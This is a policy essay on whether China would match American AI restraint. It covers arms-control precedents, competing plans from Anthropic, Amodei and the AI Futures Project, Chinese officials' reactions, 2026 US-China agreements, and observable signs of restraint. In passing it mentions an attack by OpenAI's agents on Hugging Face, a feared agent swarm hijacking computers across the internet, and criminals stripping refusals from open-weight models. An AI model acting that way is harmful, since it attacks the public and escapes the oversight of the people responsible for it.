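Governments react to one another, but the case against limits assumes that foreign developers will carry on whatever happens at home. Political scientists have two opposite predictions about how governments react, and both start from the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. When a state builds up its defences, its rival can't be sure they are only for defence, so the rival arms too and both end up in more danger. If this fear drives a race, restraint by one side should reassure the other, but a rival that wants superiority for its own sake will use that restraint to get ahead.

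In arms control, rivals have ignored some acts of restraint and matched others. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after about eighteen months. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, without a treaty or inspections. By then the Soviet Union was collapsing, and both governments wanted fewer of these weapons. The Soviet Union did not want to reduce its biological weapons when Nixon gave up the American ones, and it secretly expanded its own programme. A rival seems most likely to follow when it already has its own reasons to stop.

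Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI fits the second condition well. Project Glasswing repairs software, but the model behind it could also find ways into Chinese networks. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared the model to an automatic Gatling gun, while China was still sharpening its swords. Restraint is also hard to see, because a company that stops releasing models may still be training them.

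### Get ahead first, then negotiate

Anthropic's paper, published on 14 May 2026, describes two possible outcomes for 2028. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. China would then not match a new American model until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has done too little and Chinese models are close behind.

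The paper presents a large US lead partly as a safety measure. It argues that when rivals are nearly level, companies feel pressure to skip tests and governments are afraid to regulate. It also argues that AI safety talks with China are most likely to succeed "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", because a lead gives the US more influence.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper. He objects mainly to its timeline, in which a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding's research on earlier general-purpose technologies found that they took decades to change economies and armies. Electricity, for example, affected armies gradually, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years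 or more to affect national power, a two-year lead in models is worth less, and chip controls have more time to backfire by pushing China to build its own chip industry.

A reader of Ding's newsletter complained that he hardly considers AI that improves itself. This objection seems stronger now than in May, because Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors. But faster progress in models doesn't show that armies can put them to use faster, so Ding's historical argument is still somewhat persuasive.

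Ding also doubts that a large American lead makes the world safer, but his evidence here is weaker. The passage he quotes from Armstrong and colleagues' model of AI races is about adding more teams. When the teams in that model know each other's capabilities, a bigger lead allows the leader to be more careful, as Anthropic says. Ding's better point is that tighter chip controls make cooperation harder. Inspectors may one day want to check an agreement using hardware built into AI chips, and China is less likely to accept American hardware after years of American embargoes. He concedes that the controls might still be worth it.

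The lead-first strategy also doesn't define how large a lead is enough. Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". If the contest never ends, a government can always find a reason to wait for a larger lead before giving up any of it for caution. Most 2026 estimates put the lead at three to eight months, far short of the 12 to 24 that Anthropic hoped for, but the two governments still started talking about AI safety. This is some evidence that talks don't require a commanding lead, though they have produced only modest results so far.

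### Slow down if others do

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that AI self-improvement and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face changed his mind about speed. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

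His plan has three steps, which countries and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

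The first step is meant to make the later ones believable, since nobody can rely on a company's promise to slow down without inside access to it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) reports that six staff of the non-profit METR had such access by that month. That may reassure other American companies. But the Chinese government has little reason to trust an American evaluator, so the third step would need inspectors that both governments accept.

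On 6 December Amodei said he supported a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He thought the chances were very low, especially of keeping one going for long, but that "we should try". AsiaOne reports that he considers a general slowdown more realistic. In that scenario, democracies would hold China back with export controls and better security, and China would limit its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party.

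He also suggested narrower deals with Beijing, including a crisis hotline and a ban on using AI for biological weapons, according to yam News, a Taiwanese site. It reports his estimate that these deals, together with the controls, could give safety researchers at least one or two more years. (Reuters' account, which AsiaOne carries, attaches that estimate to a global pause instead.)

A slowdown of this kind would depend partly on agreement and partly on coercion, because being unable to get chips would slow China down whether or not it agreed to anything. The September essay that proposed coordination also recommended that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". These controls could help bring about an agreement if Washington offered to relax some of them in return for inspections, but they give China no reason to cooperate if they stay in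 place whatever it does.

### Make an agreement first

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, presents a scenario called Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan starts with an agreement between the American and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as, at the most basic level, an arms control deal in which neither country has to fear that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

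Each government would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what the others were doing. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives his reasons for thinking this is feasible. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. A secret project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the declared ones.

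That last claim holds only while the declared projects keep advancing. If they halted, a secret project with 1% of the leader's computing power could catch up in about 53 months, according to the estimate Carlsmith uses. A very long halt would therefore still need inspectors who could find most of that hidden computing power.

Plan A also includes a fallback in case the agreement fails. Each country could destroy the computing power its rival had added since the deal, either with kill switches or because the new data centers were built where the rival could easily attack them. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that the other side could destroy the buildings without bloodshed or a world war. This would remove much of the reward for breaking the deal. But hackers would be tempted to target the kill switches, and it is hard to imagine either government now agreeing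 to give its rival one.

An earlier proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has similar aims. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while leaving today's safe applications available. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for United Nations involvement too, and argues that coordination among democracies can't handle a danger as large as the one Amodei describes.

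Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a philosophical case for putting agreement first, arguing that cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits that racing promises at much lower risk. Their argument is strongest while cooperation is still possible.

### What China has said and agreed to

China's first reactions to Amodei's September essay were hostile. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiang saw a threat in a proposal that Amodei called a safety measure, which is an example of the security dilemma. Li Yong, a trade researcher whom Qi interviewed, thought that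 companies were using runaway AI as an excuse because their huge investments hadn't bought an overwhelming advantage.

The rejections continued after Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman published further essays on 30 November. Two days later, at a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen said that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that another senior adviser, Gong Ke, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and technical progress coexist.

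The government itself has been less blunt. When a reporter asked about Amodei's December post, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for a global framework and for measures to prevent AI "from getting out of control". In the quoted answer, she neither accepted nor rejected a pause.

The agreements between the United States and China are much narrower than a slowdown. The table separates these agreements from remarks, using CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

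| Date in 2026 | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September | A channel for handling AI incidents, and faster work on military crisis communications | Both governments announced an agreement after a summit in Washington |
| 19 November | Xi wants AI to stay under human control; Trump warns that regulation could hamper innovation | The leaders' positions at talks in Shenzhen |
| 20 November | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on television |
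| 2 December | China should not slow AI development | Advisers' remarks at a conference |
| 8 December | The world needs a framework for governing AI | A spokeswoman's answer to a reporter |

Only the September agreement comes from both governments, and it doesn't limit either country's AI. The military understanding is less solid. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. But it goes further than what Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

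China has signed general statements on AI, including the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which the United States also signed, and the Paris summit statement of 2025, which the United States refused to sign. Neither limits what anyone may build. China's signature on a stronger agreement would be welcome, but by itself it would give little assurance that China would comply. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly continued to develop biological weapons.

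No one has tested whether China would match American restraint, because the United States hasn't offered any. The proposals for restraint came from company executives, and Trump rejected them on the grounds that they would help China. The closest thing to a test is China's 2023 rules on AI services, which Washington did not match. Those rules did little about weapons or hacking, so American indifference is understandable, but it shows that a country can easily overlook a rival's restraint.

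### Does Beijing have its own reasons?

Amodei predicts that China will slow its AI development on its own because the Communist Party fears losing power. The Party already burdens China's AI industry with chatbot rules for political reasons, and it would presumably object even more to an AI system that nobody could control than to a chatbot that offends it. But the Party also wants AI for surveillance, censorship and the army, which gives it reasons to build stronger models under tight control.

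Open weights are a more immediate problem. A criminal who removes the refusals from a Chinese model can use it against a Chinese hospital as easily as a Dutch one. So far, Beijing hasn't stopped the releases despite this risk. A September commentary from the Hong Kong China News Agency says openness makes AI safer because outsiders can inspect the model. It describes Chinese regulation as fixing problems wherever they appear, without waiting for one comprehensive set of rules. If that is accurate, a serious accident inside China would probably change policy faster than any American argument.

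Gao's speech leaves possible room for agreement, because he would accept restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Those are close to the systems Amodei fears most, so the two men may disagree less about which AI is dangerous than about whether to slow everything else. But such restrictions depend on spotting these systems in time, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would break the limits they had set.

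Eric Xu of Huawei gave another explanation for China's lack of alarm in September. He said that Chinese developers can't yet perceive the risks American developers describe, and that they should build faster (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). If he is right, concern should grow as Chinese models improve. Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tests when the Hugging Face attack happened in July 2026, so Chinese developers might see similar behaviour in their own agents between November 2026 and February 2027, or later if OpenAI's agents were ahead of anything it had released. Xu's explanation also implies that China would become more willing to negotiate as the gap closes, which is the opposite of what Anthropic's paper expects.

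### Who uses the race argument

Technology companies have long cited China when they wanted to avoid regulation. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg brought notes to a Senate hearing with the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws, and warned that those laws could weaken America's lead over China. The argument may be right even if the person making it stands to gain, but it is a poor objection to testing requirements that would cost a company perhaps 2% of its training budget.

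One test of sincerity for people who cite the race with China is whether they support measures that would slow China at some cost to American business. The Trump administration's record is mixed. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and the administration has restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. But it still licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, though Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few.

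Companies can also use safety arguments for profit. The Hong Kong agency quotes Zhu Youping, a researcher at China's State Information Center, as saying that costly safety standards would shut out small developers and protect large American companies. This is a reasonable worry about badly written rules, but New York's law avoids this problem by covering only the largest developers.

Charlie Bullock, a critic of Anthropic quoted by yam News, said the company had backed only one federal bill, which contained none of Amodei's proposals. Amodei replied with a list of five rules Anthropic would support. He also said that in 2024 an investor had used "mafia-style threats" to press the company to oppose a Californian AI safety bill outright. He didn't name the investor, so nobody can check the story, but it suggests that companies can face pressure to oppose regulation for reasons other than foreign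 competition.

### How to tell whether a rival is holding back

Slower AI progress in China wouldn't be enough to show that it was following another country's restraint. If Moonshot releases models less often because it can't rent Nvidia chips, that will look the same from outside as choosing to hold back. The most convincing signs are actions that require a country to give something up and that have few other explanations.

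| Sign | Who could check it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing requires tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control, and blocks a model that fails | Anyone, if it publishes the decision | A political dispute with the company |
| Developers stop publishing the weights of their strongest models | Anyone | A wish to earn more from them |
| Major releases come less often | Anyone | A shortage of chips |
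| Large data centers switch from training to serving customers | Inspectors, or monitoring hardware | Commercial demand |
| A government reports a serious incident through the new channel before it becomes public | The other government | A wish to look cooperative |
| A country admits foreign inspectors to its largest data centers | Both governments | Very little, though secret sites could remain |

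Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 by two weeks, a small example of a company holding back that observers can compare with later releases. A delay of several months, or a decision never to publish, would be much stronger evidence of restraint. Most of these checks would not reveal military projects.

A government could test China's intentions by announcing a small step with an end date and saying what it expected in return. For example, the United States could require a 60-day wait before companies use new models to build their successors, and extend it only if China adopted the same rule and let inspectors check. If China refused, the United States would have lost a few weeks of progress at most.

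Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If the two governments published a text specifying which incidents each country must report, to whom and how quickly, it would go further than anything they have announced on AI so far.
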